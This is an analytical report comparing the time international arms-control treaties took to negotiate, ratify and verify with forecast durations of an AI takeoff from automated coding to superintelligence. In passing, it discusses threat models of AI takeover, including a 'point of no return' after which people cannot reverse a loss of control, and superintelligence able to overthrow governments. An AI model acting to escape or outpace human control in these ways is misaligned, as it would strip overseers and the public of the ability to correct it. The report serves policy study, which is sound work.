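# How long international agreements take, compared with how long an AI takeoff might last

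## How an agreement comes into effect, and what a takeoff is

International agreements have taken anything from weeks to decades to negotiate and put into practice. An AI takeoff, the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to far exceeding the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, might last many years or only months. If governments want to limit advanced AI by agreement, a good deal depends on which of the two is shorter. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons and provides for inspections, took 12 years to negotiate, by the count of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. It opened for signature on 13 January 1993 and became binding four years and three months later, on 29 April 1997. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario of how the next few years of AI might go. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo,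 2026) describes the scenario's takeoff as running from full coding automation to superintelligence in one year.

The comparison is a little unfair, because it sets a real treaty against one of many possible takeoff scenarios, and because governments could start talking before a takeoff began. Still, the gap is wide enough to be worth measuring properly, which requires defining when each process starts and ends.

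### The phases of an agreement

Most of the legal vocabulary comes from the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which did not enter into force until January 1980. Its rules begin once there is a text to adopt. Before then, somebody proposes an agreement and governments open talks, two stages that no legal rule defines.

A proposal can be hard to date. *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), a fact sheet from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), traces the idea of abolishing chemical weapons, rather than only banning their use, to drafts from the early 1930s, including a British one of March 1933. The conference considering these drafts collapsed in 1936, and the subject received almost no attention until the late 1960s. Counting from 1933 would give the ban a history of more than sixty years, but nobody was negotiating it for most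 of that time.

The start of talks is only slightly easier to date. Governments in Geneva took up chemical and biological weapons together in 1968, but soon split the two and dealt with biological weapons first. According to the OPCW's *Origins of the Chemical Weapons Convention and the OPCW* (2016), a fact sheet from the organisation that carries out the convention, the Geneva conference set up a working group on chemical weapons in 1980. That group didn't get the job of working out what a ban would contain until 1984, and from then on the negotiators updated a draft every year.

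States next *adopt* the text. Under the Vienna Convention, this requires the consent of all the states that drew it up or, at an international conference, normally a two-thirds majority of those voting. States also *authenticate* the text, usually by signing or initialling it, after which no state can change the wording on its own. The Geneva conference adopted the chemical weapons text on 3 September 1992.

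The legal effect of signing a treaty varies. Sometimes a signature binds a state at once, and the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* notes that this is how most bilateral treaties on routine matters work. More important treaties usually also require *ratification*, a later act by which the state formally consents to be bound. The delay gives a government time to seek approval at home, often from a legislature, and to pass any laws it will need in order to comply. The Vienna Convention sets no deadline for ratification.

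A state that has ratified a treaty may still have to wait for others to ratify before the treaty takes effect. Each treaty sets its own terms for entry into force, and one with many members commonly requires a fixed number of ratifications followed by a further delay. If the text sets no terms, every negotiating state must consent first. The Chemical Weapons Convention required 65 ratifications plus 180 days, and at least two years from the opening for signature. Hungary became the 65th state to ratify on 31 October 1996, which started the 180 days. Even if 65 states had ratified on the first day, the convention could not have bound anyone before January 1995. That two-year minimum is longer than the whole takeoff in *AI 2027*.

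The last two phases are setting up a body to run the agreement and first verifying that the parties are keeping to it. Governments can start setting up the body before the agreement takes effect, so the phases can overlap. Stock records in *The Chemical Weapons Convention* that a Preparatory Commission for the chemical weapons body held its first session in The Hague on 8 February 1993, less than four weeks after the treaty opened for signature. Over the next four years the Commission set up a laboratory and an equipment store, recruited trainee inspectors and settled several open questions about verification, so there was little left to build when the treaty took effect. Leklem reported in *CWC Parties Hold First Conference, OPCW Declared Fully Operational* that the body had 138 inspectors by the end of May 1997 and planned its first routine inspections for June.

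### What "how long it took" means

Depending on which of these phases one counts, the same treaty was either very slow or rather quick.

| Counting from | Counting to | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| First Geneva talks, 1968 | Text adopted, September 1992 | About 24 years |
| Working group set up, 1980 | Text adopted, September 1992 | About 12 years |
| Opening for signature, January 1993 | Entry into force, April 1997 | 4 years 3 months |
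| Entry into force, April 1997 | First routine inspections planned, June 1997 | About 2 months |
| First Geneva talks, 1968 | First routine inspections planned, June 1997 | About 29 years |

All of these figures are correct. UNODA's 12 years and SIPRI's start date of 1968 describe the same negotiations, and someone could pick a row to argue either that treaties are hopelessly slow or that they are manageable. Comparisons between treaties are misleading in the same way when one duration is measured to signature and another to entry into force.

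The solution is to record the same five dates for every agreement: proposal, start of talks, signature, entry into force and first inspection. "Proposal" means the formal call that led to the talks which produced the text, so the abandoned drafts of the 1930s don't count. If the call and the start of talks can't be separated, they share one date. "Start of talks" means when governments first took up the subject aiming for an agreement. If serious drafting began years later, that date is given too. For the chemical weapons ban, the proposal and start of talks both date from 1968 (the working group followed in 1980), signature from January 1993, entry into force from April 1997 and the first inspection from June 1997. Some agreements have no inspectors, so the first required report or other check counts instead. A few have nothing to record for that date.

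### Why a signature may change little

Signing a treaty doesn't necessarily reduce the danger, because a state that signs subject to ratification takes on only one legal duty. The IAEA's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* describes this duty as refraining, in good faith, from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. Under the Vienna Convention, even this duty ends once the state makes clear that it won't join. It is uncertain how much the duty would require of a country that had signed a limit on AI training. Rushing to finish a training run that the treaty was meant to prevent might well breach it, but continuing ordinary research probably wouldn't.

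Ratifications also lag well behind signatures. By mid-April 1997, 162 states had signed the Chemical Weapons Convention and 74 had ratified it, according to SIPRI. Russia, which had inherited one of the world's two enormous chemical weapons stockpiles, had signed but not ratified it, and attended the first conference of the parties as an observer. A signed treaty can also fail to take effect at all. Five powers signed an agreement on poison gas in Washington in 1922, but it never took effect because France refused to ratify it, for reasons unrelated to the article on gas.

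The deadlines in the chemical weapons treaty run from its entry into force, not from when 130 countries signed it in Paris. Countries have 30 days to declare weapons and facilities, 90 days to close production plants, two years to begin destroying the weapons and ten years to finish, with up to five more in exceptional cases.

In the years before the treaty was ready, the United States and the Soviet Union had already exchanged detailed information about their stockpiles and announced a bilateral agreement to destroy most of them and stop producing more. Some of the reduction in danger therefore came before the multilateral text existed, and well before it became law in April 1997. The date on which governments change what they do matters more than the date on which a treaty becomes law, and it can come earlier or later.

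That is also why some agreements take effect before they are law. If every government already wants the limits in place, waiting for the slowest legislature prolongs the danger they are trying to remove. States can agree to apply a treaty provisionally until it enters into force. They can also choose a form that skips ratification, such as an exchange of diplomatic notes, which governments use for its speed and sometimes to avoid legislative approval, according to the United Nations Treaty Collection. Or they can make a political commitment, which has no legal stages to pass through because it is not legally binding. These faster routes usually produce weaker commitments. For example, unless the parties have agreed otherwise, a state can end provisional application for itself just by notifying the others that it does not intend to join the treaty.

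### What a takeoff is

Measuring how long a takeoff lasts also requires a defined start and end. These definitions come from forecasters rather than lawyers, and the most explicit are from the AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*.

A takeoff starts at the **Automated Coder**, which the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines as an AI that can replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI project. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) restates the milestone as the point at which the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The company can meet this definition without laying anyone off, which makes the milestone awkward for diplomats. An agreement's entry into force is public record, but whether a company has an Automated Coder is a judgment about what its staff could do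 without their AI tools, and outsiders might learn of it late.

Takeoff is measured up to **superintelligence**, an AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project defines "much better" as ahead of the best human by twice the gap between the best human and the median professional.

The group calls the milestone between these two the superhuman AI researcher. Besides writing code, AI research requires deciding which experiments are worth running and what the results mean, a skill researchers call taste. Once AI also matches the top human researcher at this, it can do the whole job, and progress can continue without people.

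An Automated Coder speeds up progress by letting a company build its experiments sooner, and better research taste helps it learn more from each one. Both lead to better AI, which then does the next round of research. Most ordinary technologies, such as batteries, have only a weak version of this feedback loop or none, because they don't do the research that improves them.

A loop produces a fast takeoff only if each doubling of capability takes less time than the one before. Suppose, for illustration, that the first doubling takes six months. If each later doubling takes 80% as long as the one before, ten doublings take about 27 months, and the total never reaches 30 months, however many follow. (For a first doubling of length T and a ratio b below one, the limit is T/(1 − b). In practice, progress would presumably reach some ceiling on intelligence.) If each doubling instead takes 20% longer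 than the last, ten doublings take 13 years. Quite a small disagreement about the ratio can therefore separate a fast takeoff from a slow one, which is a large part of why forecasters who agree about the mechanism can disagree so much about the speed.

Several things push the ratio up. New ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Experiments need compute, the chips and data centers on which AI runs, so a company with a million AI coders and a fixed number of chips will soon have most of those coders waiting for compute. A better training method also helps only after somebody has trained a new model with it, which takes time. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added this delay to their model in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Improvements in research taste push the ratio down, because they make each unit of compute go further. AI may also push it down by speeding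 up the design and manufacture of chips.

There is some evidence that AI has begun to speed up AI research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, report an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, that the AI company Anthropic is now progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. The estimate is highly uncertain (METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times) and covers only one company. It is also weak evidence about the ratio in the previous example, because research can go faster without each doubling being quicker than the last. But it does mean that AI research can speed up before the point from which takeoff is measured.

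### Fast, moderate and slow

In this report, a takeoff from Automated Coder to superintelligence is **fast** if it takes under a year, **moderate** if it takes one to three years, and **slow** if it takes more than three. The AI Futures Project's forecasters state their odds for the same cut-offs. A four-year takeoff would count as slow, but a treaty that opened for signature on its first day and moved at the pace of the chemical weapons ban would still not be in force when the takeoff ended.

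The length of a takeoff also depends on what governments do. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has made its forecasts conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it. An agreement that held back even part of the work would lengthen the takeoff, so a quick, partial deal could allow time to negotiate a fuller one.

An agreement has to take effect before the **point of no return**, the moment after which people can no longer prevent or reverse a loss of control over AI, and that moment may come before superintelligence. Kokotajlo argues in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that it could come years before any AI visibly holds power. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, a superhuman AI is still safely confined, but nobody knows how to make such a system share human aims, others are about to build their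 own, and there isn't time to persuade them to stop. In another, fairly limited AIs have become so profitable that the political opposition to slowing down is too strong to overcome. In a third, there is no powerful AI, but persuasion tools have damaged public debate so badly that governments can't take the risk seriously. The second and third could happen in a slow takeoff, or before one begins, and would leave less time for an agreement than the length of the takeoff suggests. Kokotajlo adds that people might lose influence over the future gradually, over several years, in which case an agreement would have no single deadline.

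## How long modeled takeoffs last

The most detailed public estimates of takeoff length come from the AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project released in December 2025. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who helped build it, put the chance of a fast takeoff at 30%, a moderate one at 30% and a slow one at 40%. He got these odds by running the model and then adjusting the results by judgment. The adjustment changed the more likely outcome from a takeoff of more than three years to one of less than three years.

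### From coding to superintelligence

The forecasters simulate future AI development many times, varying their guesses for quantities that nobody has measured well. Each simulation can pass through three stages.

The first stage runs up to the Automated Coder and sets the date on which takeoff begins. METR measures the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete by how long they take people. The December model extends the trend in that length to the level that the forecasters think would be enough to replace a company's coders. They adjust the trend downwards because compute and staff can't keep growing at recent rates, and upwards because AI is starting to help with its own development.

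In the second stage, AI writes all the code, but people still choose the experiments. The stage ends when AI's research taste matches that of the top human researcher. It will be short if AI already has good taste when it takes over the coding, or if its taste improves quickly afterwards. Its length also depends on how much unlimited coding labor would speed up research. The forecasters' 90% range for that speed-up runs from 2 times to about 200 times, which reflects their uncertainty about how much a shortage of compute for experiments would slow the work.

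In the third stage, AI does the research without people and improves itself up to superintelligence. In some simulations this takes months. In others, progress stalls until the company gets more compute.

Which of these happens depends mostly on two rates. A company's software efficiency, S, is the amount of capability it gets from each unit of compute. As researchers use up the easy ideas, a given amount of research effort raises S by a smaller percentage, in proportion to 1/S^β. But better AI also has better taste, which makes the effort more productive, in proportion to S^m. With a fixed supply of compute, the growth rate of S is then proportional to S^(m − β), and each doubling of S takes 2^(β − m) times as long as the one before. If m is larger than β, the doublings keep getting faster until intelligence reaches some limit. The AI Futures Project calls this a taste-only singularity because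 improvements in taste are enough to cause it, without extra chips or further help from coding.

Lifland's median settings produce no such singularity. If only taste improved, each doubling of the speed-up that AI gives to research would take 20% longer than the last. In 38% of the simulations, each doubling takes less time than the last. In 17%, the doublings shorten at least as sharply as in the older model behind *AI 2027*, where each took about 70% as long as the one before. A simulation without the singularity can still reach superintelligence fairly soon, because the company keeps buying chips during the takeoff.

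Early takeoffs also tend to be fast in this model. Of the simulations that produce a superhuman coder (a slightly stronger milestone than the Automated Coder) in 2027, 35% speed up more sharply than the older model did, about twice the share among all simulations. If that is right, governments that had little time to prepare would also have little time once takeoff began. Kokotajlo isn't sure that earlier takeoffs would be faster. He thinks a late takeoff could be extremely fast because companies will have accumulated vast amounts of compute by then.

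### The odds for each band

Lifland stated the odds for takeoffs of under one year and under three. The other rows follow by subtraction.

| Takeoff, from Automated Coder to superintelligence | Simulations | After Lifland's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Fast (under one year) | 26% | 30% |
| Moderate (one to three years) | 17% | 30% |
| Slow (over three years, or never) | 57% | 40% |

The adjustment mostly moves probability from slow takeoffs to moderate ones. Lifland's main reason is that the model leaves out AI's effects on chip design and production, and on the wider economy. These effects take longer to arrive than better software, so they would make little difference to a six-month takeoff, but they could restart one that had stalled for lack of compute. Lifland also expects companies with a huge supply of AI labor to move into research that needs fewer experiments. Lifland thinks that accounting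 for unknown mistakes in the model would probably favor a slower takeoff, but finds the reasons to expect a faster one stronger.

In the median simulation, going from Automated Coder to superintelligence takes about five years. In an interview on episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026), Lifland gave a median of two years and an 80th percentile of ten years or a bit more. Kokotajlo's median in early 2026 was about a year and a half.

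Subtracting one of a forecaster's median dates from another does not give their median takeoff length. Lifland's median dates for the Automated Coder and for an AI that at least matches the top human experts at virtually every cognitive task were three years apart at the time of the interview. But Lifland's median for the time between the two was only about 1.25 years. The figures differ because both forecasts have long tails. Suppose the wait for an Automated Coder is equally likely to be 1, 3 or 20 years, and the takeoff after it is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 10 years, however long the wait was. The median wait is then 3 years, and the median time until the end of the takeoff is 11 years. Subtracting gives 8 years, but the median takeoff is 2 years.

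In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added training delays to the model by simulating the leading company's training runs. This made takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. In the same update, Lifland raised the estimate of how fast AI's research taste improves by about a tenth, which shortens takeoff in the model. Early results from P-Zero Research, an organisation that tests AI's research taste, had suggested that taste was improving faster than expected. The project published the resulting durations as charts. Lifland still expects a faster takeoff than the modeled one, for much the same reasons as in December. The percentages in the table are therefore still a fair guide to Lifland's view, though the share of takeoffs lasting only a few months has probably shrunk.

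These adjustments can be rough. Brendan Halstead, who first contributed a forecast in August, gave each simulated takeoff an equal chance of a two-year cap, a five-year cap, a ten-year cap or no cap, to allow for AI speeding up chip production. Each simulation also had a one-in-four chance of a six-month minimum, to allow for delays nobody has thought of. These limits apply to the period from the Automated Coder to an AI that matches the top human experts, which ends before superintelligence. Halstead chose these round numbers by hand, though it is hard to see how anyone could do much better at present.

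### Other models

Tom Davidson's earlier compute-centric model, published in 2023 by Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, estimated the time between AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, and AI that could do all of them. Davidson guessed that this would take about 10,000 times as much effective compute, which combines the amount of compute with the quality of the algorithms. The median result was three years. But the model's starting point falls well short of an Automated Coder, and its endpoint needn't be superintelligent, so the three-year estimate can't be included in the table without adjustment.

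Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, start their estimate later, once AI has taken over AI research completely, and assume no extra chips. They estimate about a 60% chance that more than three years' worth of AI progress would then happen in under a year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years' worth would. A year's worth means progress at the recent rate, which came from more chips as well as better software.

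Turning this into a takeoff length requires knowing how many years of progress, at the ordinary pace, separate an AI that can do all AI research from superintelligence. Davidson and Houlden's figures imply a better-than-even chance that the takeoff lasts under a year if the gap is three years, and about a one-in-five chance if it is ten. Lifland's 30% chance of a fast takeoff falls between the two, although the period he considers also includes the time AI needs to get from coding to research.

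Davidson and Houlden relied mainly on trends in how efficiently AI can reach a given level of performance, whereas the AI Futures Project relies on research taste. Davidson and Houlden's model also needs an estimate of how far software can improve before it hits a limit. To get one, Davidson asked various people how much more efficient than the human brain AI could become, and describes their answers as especially speculative. A reader said the range of estimates was too narrow, and Davidson agreed that this was a fair objection. A wider range would put more probability on very dramatic intelligence explosions.

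Thomas Kwa's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (METR, February 2026) is a useful check on whether the AI Futures Model's conclusions depend on its complexity, because Kwa's model has 8 parameters instead of 33. Kwa assumes that AI never quite automates all of AI research and that the tasks left to people limit how fast the whole can go. If AI does a fraction f of the work, researchers get through it 1/(1 − f) times as fast, so automating half the tasks doubles their speed and automating 99% multiplies it by 100. Research output rises by less, because extra labor brings diminishing returns and experiments still need compute.

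Kwa estimated that AI was doing between a quarter and a half of the work in January 2026. AI's share passes 99% in 2032 in the median simulation, and in most simulations research output is 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035. The model produces these results without a taste-only singularity, since it doesn't treat taste as a separate skill. Kwa says the model is about when AI research becomes automated, and that the takeoff afterwards could be faster if superhuman taste matters a lot. The model therefore can't confirm Lifland's odds, but its results suggest that someone can reject the most speculative part of the AI Futures Model and still expect AI research to speed up greatly within a decade.

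### Reasons to expect a longer takeoff

The main objection to a fast takeoff is that experiments need compute. Better research taste helps a company choose which ones to run, but eventually the company needs more chips, and chips require factories and power stations that take years to build.

Some steps also have to happen one after another. If reaching superintelligence takes four new generations of AI, and each needs four months of training, the takeoff will last at least sixteen months. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) found possible ways around both expensive experiments and months-long training runs. For example, a company might improve an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch. That seems plausible for some improvements but much less so for a new design. The AI Futures Project left retraining out of its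 model until August, and the model probably still omits other delays of this kind.

Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, asked Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, about the disagreement. Erdil gave a 10–20% chance that AI would set off a software-only singularity within three years, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. In such a singularity, AI would make something like ten years of progress in six months by making much better use of a fixed pool of chips. Erdil's estimate is lower because the feedback loop would have to continue through many factors of ten before it stopped, and he doesn't think the evidence so far is enough to be confident that it would.

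Erdil's figure covers both whether such an explosion is possible and whether it will come soon. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but someone could accept that date and still expect a very fast takeoff. Without a software-only singularity, though, progress would have to wait for more chips and data, which suggests a takeoff lasting years. Erdil's expected dates have also changed a lot. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2025, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu discussed why they thought artificial general intelligence was still three decades away.

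At the other end, Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano now sees a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government will arrive within a year if nobody slows down. Christiano had made a well-known case for slow takeoff years earlier. His new estimate would require a fast takeoff that started almost immediately.

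### How much rests on judgment

The AI Futures Project says that data supports only some of its parameter values and that the rest are intuitive guesses. One of the most important guesses is how quickly AI's research taste improves. Lifland told AXRP that essentially nobody had studied this, at least in public, so P-Zero's tests are among the first direct evidence.

Most of the difference between the project's old and new takeoff models comes from estimating that one rate differently. In the old model's central case, doublings of research speed got faster. In the new model, which came only eight months later, they get slower. Kokotajlo trusts the model less on takeoff speed than on the date of the Automated Coder, and wrote in December 2025 that the right way to model takeoff mattered more than any evidence likely to arrive within a year. So a difference of ten percentage points between two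 bands means very little. The wide spread is better supported, because several methods with different weaknesses all allow for takeoffs of months and of many years.

The AI Futures Project also assumes in its current odds that no government slows AI down, so an agreement would change those odds. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk from AI very small would take many years of slowdown. The United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland thinks a slowdown that long would probably require international coordination. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario of what the forecasters think governments should do, action by the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

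## How long arms-control and nonproliferation treaties took

A deal to slow down AI would have to hold between rival governments that don't trust each other, and it would restrict a technology that each thinks it needs for its security. The nearest precedents are the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Nine of the best known took between one and about 25 years to go from first talks to signature, and one is still not in force 30 years after it was signed.

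| Treaty | Proposal | Start of talks | Signature | Entry into force | First inspection or other check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | May 1955 | May 1955 (three-power talks October 1958) | August 1963 | October 1963 | No inspections; each side's own detectors |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | 1961 | January 1964 (first draft August 1965) | July 1968 | March 1970 | Varied, under separate safeguards agreements |
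| SALT I | December 1966 | November 1969 | May 1972 | October 1972 | No inspections; satellites |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1968 | 1968 (first draft July 1969) | April 1972 | March 1975 | None |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1968 | 1968 (working group 1980) | January 1993 | April 1997 | June 1997 |
| INF Treaty | December 1979 | November 1981 | December 1987 | June 1988 | July 1988 |
| START I | May 1982 | June 1982 | July 1991 | December 1994 | March 1995 |
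| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | August 1993 | 1994 | September 1996 | Not in force | Monitoring stations only |
| New START | April 2009 | April 2009 | April 2010 | February 2011 | April 2011 |

Some of the starting points are debatable. The Soviet Union first proposed a test ban as one item in a general disarmament plan, which also called for closing all foreign military bases. Kimball and Boese, in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40*, describe the superpowers' proposals of those years as mainly propaganda, so the count could fairly start in October 1958 instead. For the comprehensive test ban, the count starts in August 1993, when the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva adopted a mandate to negotiate it, according to a United Nations paper, although governments had been arguing about such a ban since the 1950s. The dates of the proposal, the opening of talks and the first inspection for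 the INF Treaty and START I, and of the first inspection for New START, are the ones that histories of the period usually give.

| Treaty | What it does or did | Talks to signature | Signature to entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | Bans nuclear tests except underground | 8 years 3 months | 2 months |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Bars the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries | 4 years 5 months | 1 year 8 months |
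| SALT I (the Interim Agreement) | Capped US and Soviet long-range missiles | 2 years 6 months | 4 months |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Bans biological weapons | About 4 years | Almost 3 years |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Bans chemical weapons | About 25 years (13 from the working group) | 4 years 3 months |
| INF Treaty | Eliminated US and Soviet missiles of intermediate and shorter range | 6 years | 6 months |
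| START I | Cut US and Soviet long-range nuclear forces | 9 years 1 month | 3 years 4 months |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | Would ban all nuclear tests | 2 to 3 years | 30 years so far |
| New START | Cut US and Russian long-range nuclear forces further | Just under 1 year | 10 months |

From first talks to entry into force, New START took 21 months and SALT I just under three years. The other seven treaties on the list took at least six years, so only New START and SALT I would have fit inside a moderate takeoff that began the day talks opened. The list is also a little too favorable to treaties, because it leaves out negotiations that failed to produce a signed text, such as the disarmament conference of the 1930s.

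### Ten days in Moscow

The Partial Test Ban Treaty is the usual example of a quick treaty. American, British and Soviet negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July 1963 and initialled a text on 25 July. The U.S. Department of State's history, *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space and Under Water*, puts the talks at ten days, while the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* puts them at 12. The three governments signed on 5 August, and the US Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September. It took effect on 10 October, 87 days after the talks opened. Only the three original parties had to ratify it, so it didn't depend on approval by dozens of other legislatures.

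The three powers had already spent years disagreeing, mostly about inspections. A nuclear explosion in the air is hard to hide, but an underground one can look like an earthquake on a seismograph. In the summer of 1958, experts from eight countries spent two months designing a system to police a ban on all tests, with at least 170 monitoring posts on land and ten on ships. They accepted that inspectors would sometimes have to visit a site to determine whether a tremor had been an explosion. Data from later American underground tests showed that the experts' methods for telling explosions from earthquakes were less reliable than they had believed.

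The three powers met in Geneva almost continuously from October 1958 to January 1962. They argued about who would run the monitoring posts and whether the Soviet Union could veto an inspection. The Soviet Union would allow no more than three inspections a year on its territory, and the United States eventually came down to seven. Moscow regarded any inspection as a chance to spy, and according to the JFK Library, inspectors might also have exposed Soviet exaggerations about how many weapons the country could deliver.

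During these talks, the three powers also stopped testing without a treaty. President Eisenhower offered a one-year halt in August 1958, and by early November all three had stopped. The halt lasted almost three years, with no agreed means of checking it. It was much quicker to arrange than any of the nine treaties, but it ended when the Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, only two days after announcing that it would.

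In September 1961 President Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed banning only tests in the atmosphere, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. The Soviet Union refused. In 1962 the four nuclear powers carried out a record 178 tests, and that October the Cuban missile crisis brought the superpowers close to war. On 2 July 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, called for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. When talks opened on 15 July, he withdrew an earlier offer of two or three inspections a year. The American negotiator, Averell Harriman, saw no use in arguing, according to a telegram in the U.S. Department of State's *338. Editorial Note*. Harriman and the British representative said they would prefer a complete ban but could accept one limited to those three environments, without inspections. Members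 of the American team tried to telephone Soviet geophysicists they knew, who would have been needed to discuss underground tests, but none answered.

The negotiators needed only ten days because they had dropped the part that required inspections and years of talks had already clarified the rest. They agreed to terms close to those Moscow had rejected 22 months earlier. Harriman suspected that Khrushchev's motive had changed, and that the treaty was now useful to him for isolating China, which was unlikely to join.

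The treaty achieved its main purpose of greatly reducing fallout, but it did little to slow the arms race. To win over the American military, Kennedy had promised an aggressive program of underground tests, and underground testing continued for three more decades. Kimball and Boese also argue that removing the most visible part of the problem weakened public pressure for a complete ban. Negotiators didn't finish the text of a complete ban for another 33 years. An AI agreement that covered only the activities easiest to observe might be similarly quick to negotiate, but it might also push the work somewhere harder to see.

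### Biological and chemical weapons

Governments generally treated biological and chemical weapons as one subject until 1969, when Britain submitted a draft that covered only biological weapons. The United States supported the split, arguing that many states kept chemical weapons as a deterrent and wouldn't give them up without reliable assurance that others had done the same. The U.S. Department of State's official history of the Biological Weapons Convention dates the breakthrough to 30 March 1971, when the Soviet Union stopped insisting that the two be kept together. The superpowers submitted identical drafts on 5 August, just over four months later, and the biological treaty opened for signature in April 1972.

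That treaty commits its parties to keep negotiating towards an "early agreement" on chemical weapons, which took almost 21 more years. As a rough comparison, the biological ban, which had no inspectors, took about four years to negotiate, while the chemical ban, which had an elaborate inspection system, took about 25. Verification can't explain all of the difference, because chemical weapons had also been far more useful to armies, and President Nixon had already renounced biological weapons unilaterally in November 1969. But the American argument of 1969 connected the two explanations, since a government will want more assurance before giving up a weapon it values highly.

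The Chemical Weapons Convention then took more than four years to enter into force, mostly because it needed 65 ratifications. By then, its Preparatory Commission had inspectors ready, so inspections could begin within weeks. Faster ratification probably wouldn't have brought inspections forward by the same amount, because the commission would still have needed time to recruit and train the inspectors.

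### Replacing START I in a year

New START is the best evidence that rivals can agree quickly on a treaty with inspections. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, Presidents Obama and Medvedev announced on 1 April 2009 that they would seek a treaty, formal talks began in Rome on 24 April, and the two countries signed on 8 April 2010. The chief American negotiator, Rose Gottemoeller, said in the State Department's *Briefing on New START With the Russian Federation Via Teleconference* that the negotiations took "exactly one year from start to finish".

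New START's negotiators could build on an earlier treaty. *New START Treaty*, a fact sheet from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, traces the new verification measures to START I, which had taken nine years to negotiate. The US and Russian militaries had already hosted each other's inspectors for well over a decade. The new treaty modified the old arrangements, allowing 18 on-site inspections a year and regular exchanges of data.

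The presidents also settled the treaty's scope early, signing an understanding in July 2009 that it would contain two central limits. Gottemoeller later told NTI that their agreement to limit strategic offensive forces had helped in resisting Russian attempts to bring in missile defenses. The presidents' directions also made it harder for officials on either side to stall or raise new issues.

The negotiators had about seven months before START I expired on 5 December 2009. Gottemoeller warned at the time, NTI reported, against rushing to finish if the talks were not going well. They signed New START four months late. The White House sent the treaty to the Senate in mid-May 2010, and the Senate did not approve it until 22 December, by 71 votes to 26. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Remarks at New START Treaty Discussion at the Brookings Institution* that month, a full year had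 passed with no data exchanges and no opportunity to inspect Russian forces. New START took effect 14 months after START I expired, so two governments that both wanted inspections and already knew how to carry them out went without them for longer than a fast takeoff would last.

### How far verification lagged

Inspections under the INF Treaty, START I, the Chemical Weapons Convention and New START all began within about three months of entry into force. Negotiators had written the inspection arrangements into the treaties, so most of the delay came earlier, in negotiating and ratifying them. Destroying the weapons took longer than starting the inspections. The Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* lists 2,692 missiles to be eliminated under the INF Treaty, with a final deadline of June 1991, three years after the treaty took effect.

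SALT I avoided the delay. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that the two countries checked compliance with satellites rather than inspectors, and that each promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring. This was possible because both already had satellites and the agreement limited objects large enough for satellites to photograph. Still, almost three years passed between the American proposal and the first session, which was longer than the talks themselves lasted. The encyclopedia entry *SALT Treaties* attributes some of that wait to the Soviet Union, which equivocated until May 1968.

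Progress was much slower when a treaty left verification for later. The NPT relies on safeguards, under which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries aren't diverting nuclear material from power stations and other peaceful uses into weapons. The treaty requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, but they had to negotiate the details with the IAEA in separate agreements, individually or in groups. Some feared that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage, since the nuclear powers were exempt.

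To reassure them, the United States offered in December 1967 to open its own facilities to inspection, except those with direct national security significance. The U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* gives the dates when the nuclear powers acted on such offers. Britain concluded its agreement in 1976. The American agreement took effect in December 1980, 13 years after the offer and more than ten after the treaty did. France took about four years from the start of negotiations in 1977, and the Soviet Union took three from its announcement in 1982. China declared its willingness in September 1985, and the IAEA's board approved an agreement three years later. These agreements were gestures of fairness, and no one's safety depended on them, so they are a poor guide to how fast the IAEA could move in an emergency. They do suggest that years can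 pass between a promise to accept inspectors and an agreement that lets them in.

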